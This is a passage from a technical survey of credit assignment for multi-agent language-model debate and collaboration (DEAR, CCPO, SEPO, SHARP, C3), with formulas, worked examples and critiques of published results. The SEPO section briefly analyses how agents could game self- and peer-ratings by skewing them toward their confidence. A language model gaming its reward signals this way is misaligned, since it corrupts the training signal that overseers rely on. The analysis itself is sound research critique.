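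Agents in MLC keep their roles, whereas *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) matches models to roles separately for each question.

### DEAR: choosing whom to read

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Hao Wu and colleagues leave the language models unchanged and train two small policies to manage the debate between them. The system, DEAR, is meant to stop models from abandoning a right answer because the majority disagrees. In the setup described here, three models debate for three rounds.

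1. Each model writes its reasoning and a short conclusion.
2. A text encoder turns both into vectors. For each pair of models, the program averages the similarity of their conclusions and of their reasoning, giving a score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues call these scores group evidence.
3. The program converts the scores into a belief $b_{ij}$ that model $i$ has in model $j$, and an uncertainty $u_i$.
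4. A selection policy decides, for each model and each of its peers, whether the model will read that peer's answer.
5. A behaviour policy sets each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and its top-p, which limits them to the likeliest words.
6. The models write their next replies. A model with no peers to read gets a prompt to recheck its own work.

The conversion in step 3, for $V$ models, is

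$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}} .$$

If model 1 has scores of 0.9 and 0.5 with its two peers, its beliefs are 0.20 and 0.11 and its uncertainty is 0.68. Before the behaviour policy acts, the program uses Dempster's rule, a formula for combining partly conflicting evidence, to merge each model's beliefs with those of its selected peers.

These scores measure agreement, not correctness. If two models answer C and one answers D, the scores could be the same whether C or D is right. The policies can therefore learn only what tends to help for a given pattern of disagreement.

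In one printed example, the models answered a physics question about the number of loops in a diagram. Agent 1 correctly answered three, while agents 2 and 3 answered six. The selection policy isolated agent 1 for the next round and let the other two read everyone's answers. All three models had started at a temperature of 0, and the behaviour policy raised agent 1's only to 0.10 but the others' to 0.75 and 0.70. Agent 3 then reworked the calculation and switched to three, and agent 2 did the same a round later. The team earned its reward, but the reward could have resulted from isolating agent 1, from the higher temperatures, or from agent 3 rechecking its work.

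### Dividing the advantage in sequence

Both policies learn from one reward, which arrives after the last round if the group's final answer is correct. Like MAPoRL, DEAR uses generalised advantage estimation. The advantage of the choices in round $t$ adds up the changes $\delta$ in a value critic's prediction from that round on, with the actual reward taking the place of the last prediction:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

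with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. If the prediction rises by 0.2 after the second answers and the team's success adds another 0.2, the policies' choices after the first answers get $0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.39$, and those after the second get 0.2. This separates the rounds but not the two policies.

To separate the policies, Wu and colleagues turn to a result from Kuba and colleagues called the multi-agent advantage decomposition. Put the agents in any order. Let $Q(s, a_{1:m})$ be the expected return when the first $m$ agents take the given actions and the rest act as usual, and define agent $m$'s advantage as

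$$A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m) = Q(s, a_{1:m}) - Q(s, a_{1:m-1}) .$$

Then the advantage of the joint action is exactly

$$A(s, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m) .$$

The team's gain is what the first agent's choice adds on average, plus what the second agent's choice adds given the first, and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so this equality holds for any team with a common reward.

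But the shares depend on the order. Suppose DEAR's policies each choose between two equally likely options, and the team's chance of success is as follows.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Minority isolated | 50% | 80% |
| Minority reads the others | 70% | 60% |

The average is 65%, so isolation with a high temperature has a 15-point advantage. If selection comes first, isolation adds nothing, because it also averages 65%, and the temperature adds all 15 points. In the reverse order, the temperature adds 5 and isolation adds 10. Selection first is the natural order for DEAR, because its selection policy acts first. Wu and colleagues claim that the result "cannot be meaningfully attributed" to either policy alone, but with this order fixed, the decomposition attributes all 15 points to the temperature.

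### Updating one policy after the other

The decomposition suggests updating the agents in turn, so that each responds to the changes already made. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which updating both agents at once makes the team worse off. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team gets 2 if they differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. If each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7, switching to 1 gives either agent an expected return of $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 = 1.1$, compared with 0.6 for choosing 0. When both switch at once, the team's expected return falls from 0.75 to −1. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2's best response is to choose 0, and the team gets 2.

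Heterogeneous-agent PPO, or HAPPO, builds this order into PPO. The difficulty is that the trainer sampled its data before agent 1 changed. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the ratios of each agent's new action probability to its old one. The second agent's expected advantage under both new policies is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[A_2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r_2 - 1)\, r_1\, A\big] .$$

*Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out in its account of HAPPO that one joint advantage function therefore works for every agent. The "−1" doesn't affect the second agent's gradient, so the trainer can run ordinary PPO on the second policy with $M = r_1 A$ in place of $A$.

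DEAR updates the selection policy first, then trains the behaviour policy with a sequential surrogate advantage, $M_t = r_1 \hat A_t$, where $r_1$ is the selection policy's new probability of the sampled reading choices divided by its old one. If the update raised that probability from 0.20 to 0.24, then $r_1 = 1.2$ and an advantage of 0.39 becomes 0.47. If the probability fell to 0.16, the advantage becomes 0.31. The behaviour policy therefore learns more from situations that the new selection policy will produce more often.

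This corrects for the change in the first policy, but it doesn't separate the two policies' credit. In the isolation example, both policies still receive the joint +15 points, although selection's own share is zero. The surplus cancels on average, as with any baseline, but it adds noise until enough samples are averaged.

The correction probably matters less in DEAR than in the two-agent game. In that game, each agent chooses without knowing the other's action, while DEAR's behaviour policy acts after the peers have been chosen, and its input reflects which peers each model will read. A new selection policy therefore changes how often each situation comes up more than it changes the best temperature in that situation. The published pseudocode also computes $M$ before updating the selection policy, when $r_1$ is still 1 and the correction does nothing, so the benefit depends on whether the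 real code follows the text instead. Wu and colleagues report no run with independent PPO that would show the difference.

Kuba and colleagues prove that sequential updates never lower the team's return if each update's estimated gain outweighs a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty's coefficient contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at DEAR's setting of $\gamma = 1$, so the guarantee doesn't cover DEAR. Zhong and colleagues add that the theory assumes every agent observes the full state. According to *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), the theory also requires policies that share no parameters. This rules out debaters that are copies of one model, though DEAR's two policies could meet the condition.

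### What DEAR gained

Wu and colleagues trained the policies on one maths dataset and one question-answering dataset, then tested each on four datasets of the same kind. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets.

| System | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, questions | GPT-4o-mini, maths | GPT-4o-mini, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 62.3 (1.5) | 61.7 (0.8) | 57.2 (0.7) | 67.3 (0.5) |
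| Vote among 3 agents | 65.2 (4.5) | 68.2 (3.0) | 55.5 (2.0) | 68.9 (1.7) |
| Vote among 16 answers | 66.6 (23.7) | 66.9 (11.9) | 59.7 (11.1) | 70.3 (9.3) |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3 (33.5) | 65.5 (24.3) | 56.9 (22.2) | 69.6 (19.5) |
| DEAR | 72.3 (10.9) | 73.7 (7.6) | 65.1 (11.1) | 75.0 (8.4) |

DEAR beats the best alternative by about five points in every column and uses a third to a half of the tokens of ordinary debate. With Qwen on GSM8K, its maths training set, it barely improves on ordinary debate (94.0% against 93.5%). The large gains are on harder problems, such as GSM-Hard, where accuracy rises from 61.5% to 73.5%.

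Reading fewer peers can't explain all of the token savings. On AIME24, three separate first answers take 11,700 tokens and a whole DEAR debate takes 21,200, so either the later replies in the debate must be much shorter than the first ones or some debates must end early.

The prompt may also explain part of the accuracy gain. DEAR prompts each model to rework the key steps before reading its peers' answers, and to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific error. Wu and colleagues gave the baselines the same personas, but they don't say whether the baselines also used this prompt. On GSM8K, models with a correct minority answer switched to a wrong majority answer 43.3% of the time in ordinary debate and 12.5% under DEAR. Models with a wrong minority answer switched to a correct majority answer 65.2% of the time in ordinary debate and 84.2% under DEAR. Cutting links alone should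 make both kinds of switch rarer, whereas a prompt that makes models check objections could reduce the harmful switches and increase the helpful ones.

The ablations suggest that it matters which peers each model reads. Accuracy fell when every model read every peer and when none read any, and it fell further than when the behaviour policy or the personas were removed. Neither test compares the learned choices with random ones that leave out as many links. The closest comparison is with RUMAD, which also trains a policy to choose the links but does not change the sampling settings. With six models and six rounds, DEAR averaged 70.0% and RUMAD 64.0%, for about the same number of tokens.

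When the policies received raw similarity scores instead of the beliefs and uncertainties computed from them, GPT-4o-mini's average on four datasets fell from 76.6% to 73.5%. The conversion adds no information, since the original scores can be recovered exactly as $e_{ij} = V b_{ij}/u_i$, so it can only make the policies easier to train. Wu and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that the conversion identifies whom each model should consult.

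Policies trained on science questions raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.8% to 64.5%, compared with 68.8% for policies trained on maths. This fits with the policies' inputs, which describe agreement rather than subject matter, though any benefit from the prompt would also transfer from science to maths.

### Training only the moderator

*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains only a moderator, so there is no credit to divide among agents. Two fixed models debate for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the latest answers, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. Training uses GRPO on stored debates, with eight sampled decisions for each prompt.

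The reward adds one point each for correct formatting, for stopping if and only if a debater has the right answer, and for a right final answer. A well-formatted decision therefore earns one to three points.

| Debaters' current answers | Continue | Stop with a right answer | Stop with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| None right | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When no debater is right, the moderator earns 2 points for continuing, whether or not more discussion would help. It therefore learns to detect whether a right answer is already present, rather than whether another round is worth running. It also gains nothing by solving the problem itself.

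With Llama-3.1-8B, training raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points on all five test sets. The number of times the moderator chose a wrong answer when a debater had given the right one fell from 185 to 45 in total. The published counts imply that every right answer the trained moderator gave had already come from a debater, whereas the untrained moderator solved 14 MATH500 problems that neither debater had.

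### What fixed debaters can't learn

When the debaters are fixed, the same decision in the same situation has the same chance of success throughout training, so stored debates don't go out of date. The debaters also can't learn to fall silent or to fool a verifier. DEAR's selection policy makes only six yes-or-no choices per round, so one GPU can train the system in under five hours. DEAR also works with closed models, whose weights are unavailable.

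The drawback is that the debaters never learn to write better arguments or make better use of them, which is where MAPoRL's gain on GSM8K came from. A policy can only arrange for good replies that the models already produce. That limit can be tight. On 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, Hu and colleagues' trained moderator answered 336 correctly, and at least one debater had given the right answer to 351 before the debate stopped. The untrained moderator let debates run longer, and debaters gave the right answer to 385. Even then, neither debater had given the right answer to the other 115.

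## Scoring an agent by removing it: CCPO and related methods

MLC and DEAR rely on trained value estimates to divide the team's credit. A more direct method, much older than language models, is to measure an agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that agent.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks in which each router sends its packets down the path with the least delay for those packets, which can make everyone worse off. In one road example, six drivers split evenly between two routes and each face a delay of 83. After a new road links the routes, two drivers end up on each of three paths, and because the paths overlap, every driver's delay rises to 92. The remedy is to give each agent a goal it can advance only by improving the whole system.

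A difference reward does this. In the form given by Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is its action, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a default action. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

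The subtraction helps because it cancels much of the noise from the other agents' behaviour. Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* with 100 simple agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty device in a set. Agents that received the shared score had difficulty learning, while those that received the score minus its average over their own possible actions did best.

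Foerster and colleagues point out that the default action can be hard to choose. In a vote, the obvious default is to leave the agent out.

### Three ways to credit a vote

Suppose agents 1 and 2 end a debate with the right answer, agent 3 ends with a wrong one, and a majority vote decides the team's answer. A tie scores 1/2. The majority is right, so the shared reward gives every agent 1. Removing agent 1 leaves a tie, so agent 1's credit is the drop in score, $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. Agent 2 gets the same credit. Without agent 3 the team is still right, so agent 3 gets 0.

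COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, replaces the single default with an average over everything the agent might have done:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a', a_{-i}).$$

Here $Q$ is a centralised value critic's estimate of the team's return. If each agent is right 70% of the time, agent 1's baseline is 0.7, because the vote follows its answer when the other two disagree. Its advantage is +0.3. Agent 3 can't change the result, so its advantage is 0.

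The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also considers smaller teams. Let $v(S)$ be the score of a group $S$ drawn from the $n$ agents in $N$. Agent $i$'s credit is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Agent $i$'s Shapley value is what it adds on average if the agents join the team one at a time in random order. Agent 3 adds nothing if it joins first or last. If it joins second, which happens in two of the six orders, it turns a right answer into a tie and adds −1/2, so its average is −1/6. Agents 1 and 2 each get 7/12. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full team's score and the empty group's score, and that difference is 1 here.

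The table compares the rules for other votes too, assuming that agents with wrong answers all give the same one.

| Final answers | Shared reward | Removal | COMA | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Right, right, wrong | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7/12, 7/12, −1/6 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1/2, −1/2 | 0, −0.7, −0.7 | 1/2, −1/4, −1/4 |

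### What each rule would teach

When all three agents are right, removal gives each of them a credit of 0. A wrong answer from one of them would also have earned that agent 0, so removal doesn't discourage right answers. The reward without the agent serves as a baseline, like COMA's average, and on average removal trains the agent towards the same goal as the shared reward.

It changes the noise. The table extends the earlier count of sampled debates needed for a reliable update when each debater is independently right 70% of the time.

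| Credit for agent 1 | Three debaters | Nine debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared majority vote | 25 | 132 |
| COMA, with an exact value critic | 13 | 48 |
| Removal | 7 | 31 |

Scoring an agent by removing it needs about a quarter as many debates as using the shared reward. It also needs no extra model calls, because the trainer only has to recount the votes without that agent.

Rewarding agents by their Shapley value changes the training goal. With three agents, each one is trained to raise an equally weighted average of three scores: its score alone, its average score in a pair and the full team's score. When the other two agents are both right, a right answer gets a reward 1/2 higher than a wrong one, although the vote comes out the same. Agents therefore keep practising on questions that the team already gets right. This reward could be harmful where a useful contribution, such as a hint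 that only helps a partner, has no value by itself.

None of these rules accounts for persuasion when applied only to the final votes. Suppose agent 1 alone finds the right answer in round 1 and convinces the others. All three end up right, so removal gives each 0 and the Shapley value gives each 1/3, including the two that copied. Or suppose agent 3 persuades the others to adopt a wrong answer and then corrects only its own. Removal gives it 0 and the Shapley value gives it +1/2, even though it caused the failure.

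### CCPO and the Solver-only run

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind MLC) apply removal to a chain of two language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. They found that in some pairs the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker, yet a shared reward would still have credited the Thinker for every success.

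Their method, CCPO, samples $N$ team runs for each question. It also samples $N$ runs in which the Solver answers from the question alone. The Thinker's credit in run $j$ is

$$\Delta^{(j)} = R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

The trainer rescales this using running averages and compresses it into the range from −1 to 1. It then normalises the result within each question's group, as GRPO does.

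The Solver needs a different signal because the team has no final answer without it. Its reward combines the two results, each normalised to $z$:

$$r_{\text{Solver}}^{(j)} = g\, z_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} + (1-g)\, z_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_\Delta/\sigma_\Delta}},$$

with $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the running mean and standard deviation of $\Delta$. The weight $g$ is meant to make the Solver rely on the team result when the Thinker has been helping. In practice it probably stays near one half. One trained pair scored 61.0% on MATH500 together and 56.4% without the Thinker's message. A gain of that size during training would give a $g$ of only about 0.52.

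With $g$ at one half, CCPO comes close to the Shapley value. A Thinker alone gives no answer and scores 0, so the Thinker's Shapley value is half of $\Delta$ and the Solver's is the average of the joint and solo results. Li and colleagues present CCPO as an alternative to Shapley credit that needs less computation, but it saves little with only two agents.

The Solver's reward may be flawed. The solo result comes from a separate answer, so it doesn't measure the quality of the Solver's answer in the team run. The published description gives one advantage for each pair of runs and doesn't specify whether training also uses the text of the solo answer. If training uses only the team answer, nearly half of the Solver's reward is noise.

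### Unbiased, but is it less noisy?

The main theorem applies the baseline rule to removal. Subtracting the result without agent $k$ leaves agent $k$'s expected gradient unchanged if that result doesn't depend on what agent $k$ wrote. The Solver-only run meets this condition for the Thinker because the Solver's input doesn't include the Thinker's text.

The unchanged expected gradient also limits what CCPO can do about free-riding. Li and colleagues argue that a redundant Thinker gets $\Delta = 0$ and so avoids the undeserved reinforcement that a shared reward would give it. The two rewards do differ on an individual run, but before rescaling, the Thinker's average update is the same under both. Any benefit has to come from less noise or from the other changes to the reward.

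The theorem's second part gives a condition for lower variance. Among baselines that don't depend on agent $k$'s text, the best one is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_k\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_k\|^2\big]},$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the log-probability of agent $k$'s text. CCPO's estimate is less noisy than the raw shared reward if the counterfactual result is closer to $b^*$ than zero is, in a weighted mean-square sense. Li and colleagues don't assume that this always holds.

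With a single solo run scored 0 or 1, the condition reduces to $b^* \ge 1/2$, however accurate the Solver is. If right and wrong runs have gradients of similar size, $b^*$ is roughly the team's success rate. Subtracting the solo result then reduces noise on questions the team usually gets right and adds noise on questions it usually gets wrong.

The relevant comparison, though, is with the group's average rather than zero, because GRPO already subtracts that average from a shared reward. Suppose the team is right 70% of the time on some question and the Solver alone 60%. The shared reward has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ around its average. The difference between independent runs of the team and the Solver alone has a variance of $0.21 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.45$, more than twice as much.

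A group of four runs shows the effect. It assumes a running mean of zero for $\Delta$.

| Run | Team | Solver alone | $\Delta$ | Thinker's advantage, CCPO | Thinker's advantage, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | +1 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | +1 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.51 | −1.73 |

The Thinker's first three messages all led to a right answer. CCPO discourages the first one only because the solo run that happened to be paired with it also succeeded. If all four team runs had been right, with the same solo results, the shared reward would have produced no update, while CCPO would have given two messages +1 and the other two −1 by chance.

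Removing a vote reduces noise because both terms use the same answers from the other agents, so the random variation in those answers cancels. A fresh solo run adds its own noise. Averaging the four solo results before subtracting them would remove this extra noise, but the average would be the same for every run, so it would cancel when the trainer centres the group.

### What CCPO gained

Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 maths problems. They compared CCPO against the shared reward used in ReMA, a system whose reasoning agent was later found to be "lazy". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with GRPO as the optimiser.

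| Base model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO | Minerva, shared | Minerva, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 16.5 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 26.8 | 27.9 |

CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 with all four models, and higher on Minerva too. The four MATH500 gains total 31 more correct answers out of 2,000, or about one standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the drop from 57.5% to 45.0% is five problems and the largest gain is six. On AIME25, both models with reported scores solved one or two fewer problems out of 30 with CCPO.

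CCPO's advantage disappears with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the probability ratio to whole answers instead of single tokens. Across two models and five test sets, CCPO beat the shared reward four times, lost three times and tied three times. On MATH500, OLMo3-7B scored 84.4% with CCPO, down from 87.0% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues nonetheless write that both of their credit methods outperform the shared reward in this comparison.

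These results come from single training runs, and CCPO used more computation than the shared-reward baseline because it generates a solo answer for every pair of team messages, which increases sampling by half. The baseline would have used about the same number of model calls with six team runs per question instead of four.

Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker's message from three CCPO-trained pairs. MATH500 accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the message helped the Solver somewhat. They don't report the same test for pairs trained on a shared reward, so the result doesn't show whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful. They also don't test the Thinker's new credit and the Solver's new reward separately.

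### SEPO: letting the agents rate each other

SEPO, a second method in the same paper, avoids the solo runs by asking the agents who deserves the credit. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale. An agent's combined score $s_i$ is a weighted average of its own rating and its partner's rating of it, and its share is $w_i = s_i/(s_1 + s_2)$. The bonus $\beta_i$ is that share minus its average over the runs for the same question. With $R = +1$ for a right final answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, the reward is

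$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,\beta_i & \text{if the team is right,} \\ -1 - 0.2\,\beta_i & \text{if the team is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

An agent with a larger share gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure. The bonus changes the reward by at most 0.2, so a right answer always gets a much higher reward than a wrong one.

The ratings can still determine the advantages, as answer length can under GRPO. If every run for a question gets the same result, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences. Four successful runs with rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as the advantages for a real difference in correctness.

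If training also updates the text of the ratings, agents can learn to game them. The two shares add up to 1, so raising one agent's share lowers the other's. An agent that expects the team to be right earns more by rating itself high and its partner low, and one that expects a failure earns more by doing the opposite. Its ratings would then reflect its confidence in the final answer rather than each agent's contribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that self- and peer-ratings can be "noisy or exploitable" and recommend calibrated scales and reliable outside checking.

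In the GSPO comparison, SEPO matched CCPO on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B (59.2%) and the shared reward with OLMo3 (87.0%). On AMC23, it solved three fewer problems than the shared reward with one model and one more with the other. Without a report of how the ratings changed during training, we can't tell from these results whether agents learned to game the ratings.

### SHARP: Shapley in name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. All of them are the same model with different prompts. The paper presents the Shapley formula but finds it too expensive to compute, and instead removes one worker $m$ at a time from the finished run $\tau$:

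$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

This is a difference reward. It would give each agent 0, not 1/3, in the vote where all three are right. Each worker's total reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times this credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

In one example, the question was what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found 92%, and the planner gave that as the answer. When the worker's report was hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker got full credit.

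Hiding an agent's report doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Suppose worker 1 finds out who directed a film, and the planner then asks worker 2 where that director was born. SHARP's definition preserves the other agents' interactions, so worker 2's question still contains the director's name after worker 1's report is removed. The team would still answer correctly, and worker 1 would get no credit for an essential step. The same problem arises in a debate when one agent copies another's answer.

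The planner's credit is a constant $\lambda$ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This can reward a planner for depending on its workers. For example, with one worker and $\lambda = 0.5$, and ignoring tool scores, a planner earns 0.9 if it would have been right without the worker's report and 1.35 if it needed the report.

Full SHARP scored 50.76% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, compared with 47.00% without removal credit. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%. The test used 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about five points). Each training batch took 1,345 seconds instead of 684. After training, only about 13% of worker calls helped and 4% did harm, so removing a worker usually changed nothing and its credit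 was zero.

### Removing an agent from a debate with several rounds

To credit an agent for persuading others, the trainer has to remove it from the start of the debate and have the others rewrite their later messages. If agent 1 convinced two peers that would otherwise have been right only 20% of the time, this method would give it an average contribution of 0.8 in the debates it won. Removing only its final vote would give it zero, because the two peers would still vote for the right answer.

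The other agents' first-round answers can be reused, since they were written without seeing agent 1's. This saves computation and means that the real debate and the re-run share some of the same randomness, unlike CCPO's two runs. With three agents and three rounds, the original debate takes nine messages, and removing each agent once takes 12 new ones. Computing the Shapley value also requires running each agent alone, which brings the total to 18 new messages. With nine agents, still over three rounds, removal takes 144 new messages and the exact Shapley value takes 4,590.

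A single number per agent still doesn't show which of its messages mattered. To estimate this, the trainer could remove the agent at different points. Suppose the team is right 90% of the time when agent 1 stays throughout, 80% when it leaves after round 1, and 40% when it never takes part. Its first message then gets a credit of 0.4, and its later messages get 0.1 in total. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) stresses that different replacements and different ways of continuing a run measure different quantities, so a method has to specify both.

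Wolpert and Tumer's work suggests a baseline that needs no new model calls. They neutralise everything an agent's action affects, including later effects, instead of simulating what would have happened without that action. When every debater reads the whole transcript, agent 1's first message can affect every message after round 1. The trainer would therefore discard all the later messages and compare the final result with a vote among the other agents' first answers. This is a valid baseline for agent 1's first message, but it ignores how much the others would have improved by debating among themselves, so it usually overstates agent 1's contribution.

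Re-running the debate without one agent has a related weakness, because accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to what that agent wrote. Two debaters can tie where three can't, and agents that have always had two peers may do worse with one simply because the prompt is unfamiliar. The removed agent would still get credit for the drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues object more generally that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than its message, and changes what every later agent reads.

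## Replacing one message and re-running the rest: C3

A trainer can change one of an agent's messages instead of removing the agent. Chen and colleagues' version of this method is called credit assignment by counterfactual continuation, or C3. It samples every alternative message from the agent's ordinary prompt and continues the conversation to the end from each one. ACC-Collab's partial trajectory reward has a similar aim, but in practice it looks only one round ahead and compares an ordinary message with one steered toward a target answer.

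### The estimator

For one message, the procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the models' weights, run a conversation and record it.
2. Go back to the point where the agent wrote the message, and sample $n$ alternatives from the same prompt.
3. Insert each alternative, let the models finish the conversation $c$ times, and score every final answer.
4. Compare each alternative's average score with the average for the others.

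With $R_{j,m}$ for the score of the $m$-th continuation of alternative $j$, the credit is

$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k .$$

In the gem problem, agent 2's opening message introduced the correct total of 595. Suppose four alternative messages at that point are each continued four times, and lead to a right final answer in four, two, one and one of those continuations. Their averages are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their credits are +0.67, 0, −0.33 and −0.33. Agent 2's repetition of 595 in round 3 would get almost no credit, because almost any alternative would also have contained 595.

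PPO then applies each message's credit to all of its tokens. The baseline leaves out the alternative's own score, so the credit is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, and the method doesn't need a trained value critic.

### What the transcript has to contain

The re-run is a fair comparison only if the recorded transcript contains everything that affects what follows. Chen and colleagues call this condition "the trace is the state". Write $\tau$ for the transcript before the message, $S$ for the complete state of the system at that point, $Y$ for all later messages and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for inserting alternative $a$. The condition is that, for every alternative,

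$$P(Y, R \mid \tau, \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(Y, R \mid S, \mathrm{do}(a)) .$$

C3 works with an ordinary debate because a program builds every prompt from the question and earlier messages, so the trainer can replace one message and rebuild the prompts that follow. Agents don't have to see the whole transcript. If agent 3 reads only agent 2's messages, the trainer just needs a record of who reads whom. The agents can sample their replies randomly, since they draw new samples in each continuation. The debate can also include a summariser, which can write a new summary after each alternative message.

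The condition fails if something outside the record influences later messages. If an agent keeps private notes between rounds, the record must include them. If an agent searches the web, the results must be logged or the search must be repeatable under the same conditions.

If all three agents write at once in round 2, agents 2 and 3 haven't read agent 1's message from that round, so when the trainer replaces it, it can either keep their round 2 messages or sample new ones. Both choices give the right credit on average, but keeping the messages makes agent 1's credit depend on what the other two happened to write.

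In the last round, for example, if the peers' answers are fixed, agent 1's vote either decides the result or doesn't, so a right answer earns either 1 or 0 more than a wrong one. Averaging this difference over many sampled sets of peer answers would give a value close to its mean every time, which is 0.42 in the earlier example of three debaters who are each right 70% of the time. This takes almost no extra compute in the last round, because four alternatives from each of three agents can be combined into 64 different votes without generating any more text.

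### How accurate is the credit?

Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on two-agent teams in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor reads it and solves the problem. Both were copies of Qwen3-4B with fixed weights. For each plan, they sampled four alternatives and continued each one four times. They ranked the alternatives by C3's credit and compared the ranking with a reference based on 16 new continuations of each.

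C3's average rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A value critic trained to score individual messages reached 0.29. A second set of 16 continuations reached 0.73, and C3 came close to that with a quarter as many. A perfectly accurate estimator could score higher than 0.73.

The comparison favours C3 in one respect, because C3 measures what happens after the messages it ranks, while the critic has to predict it from the text. The critic was also a small text encoder trained on 400 decision points. Doubling and quadrupling the training data did not close the gap, but a critic built on a full language model, like the ones Liu and colleagues train, might do better.

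The two-agent chain was the easiest case. Chen and colleagues tested only the first message in each of six workflows. They split each alternative's four continuations into two halves and measured how well the rankings from the two halves agreed.

| Workflow | Reliability | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
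| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

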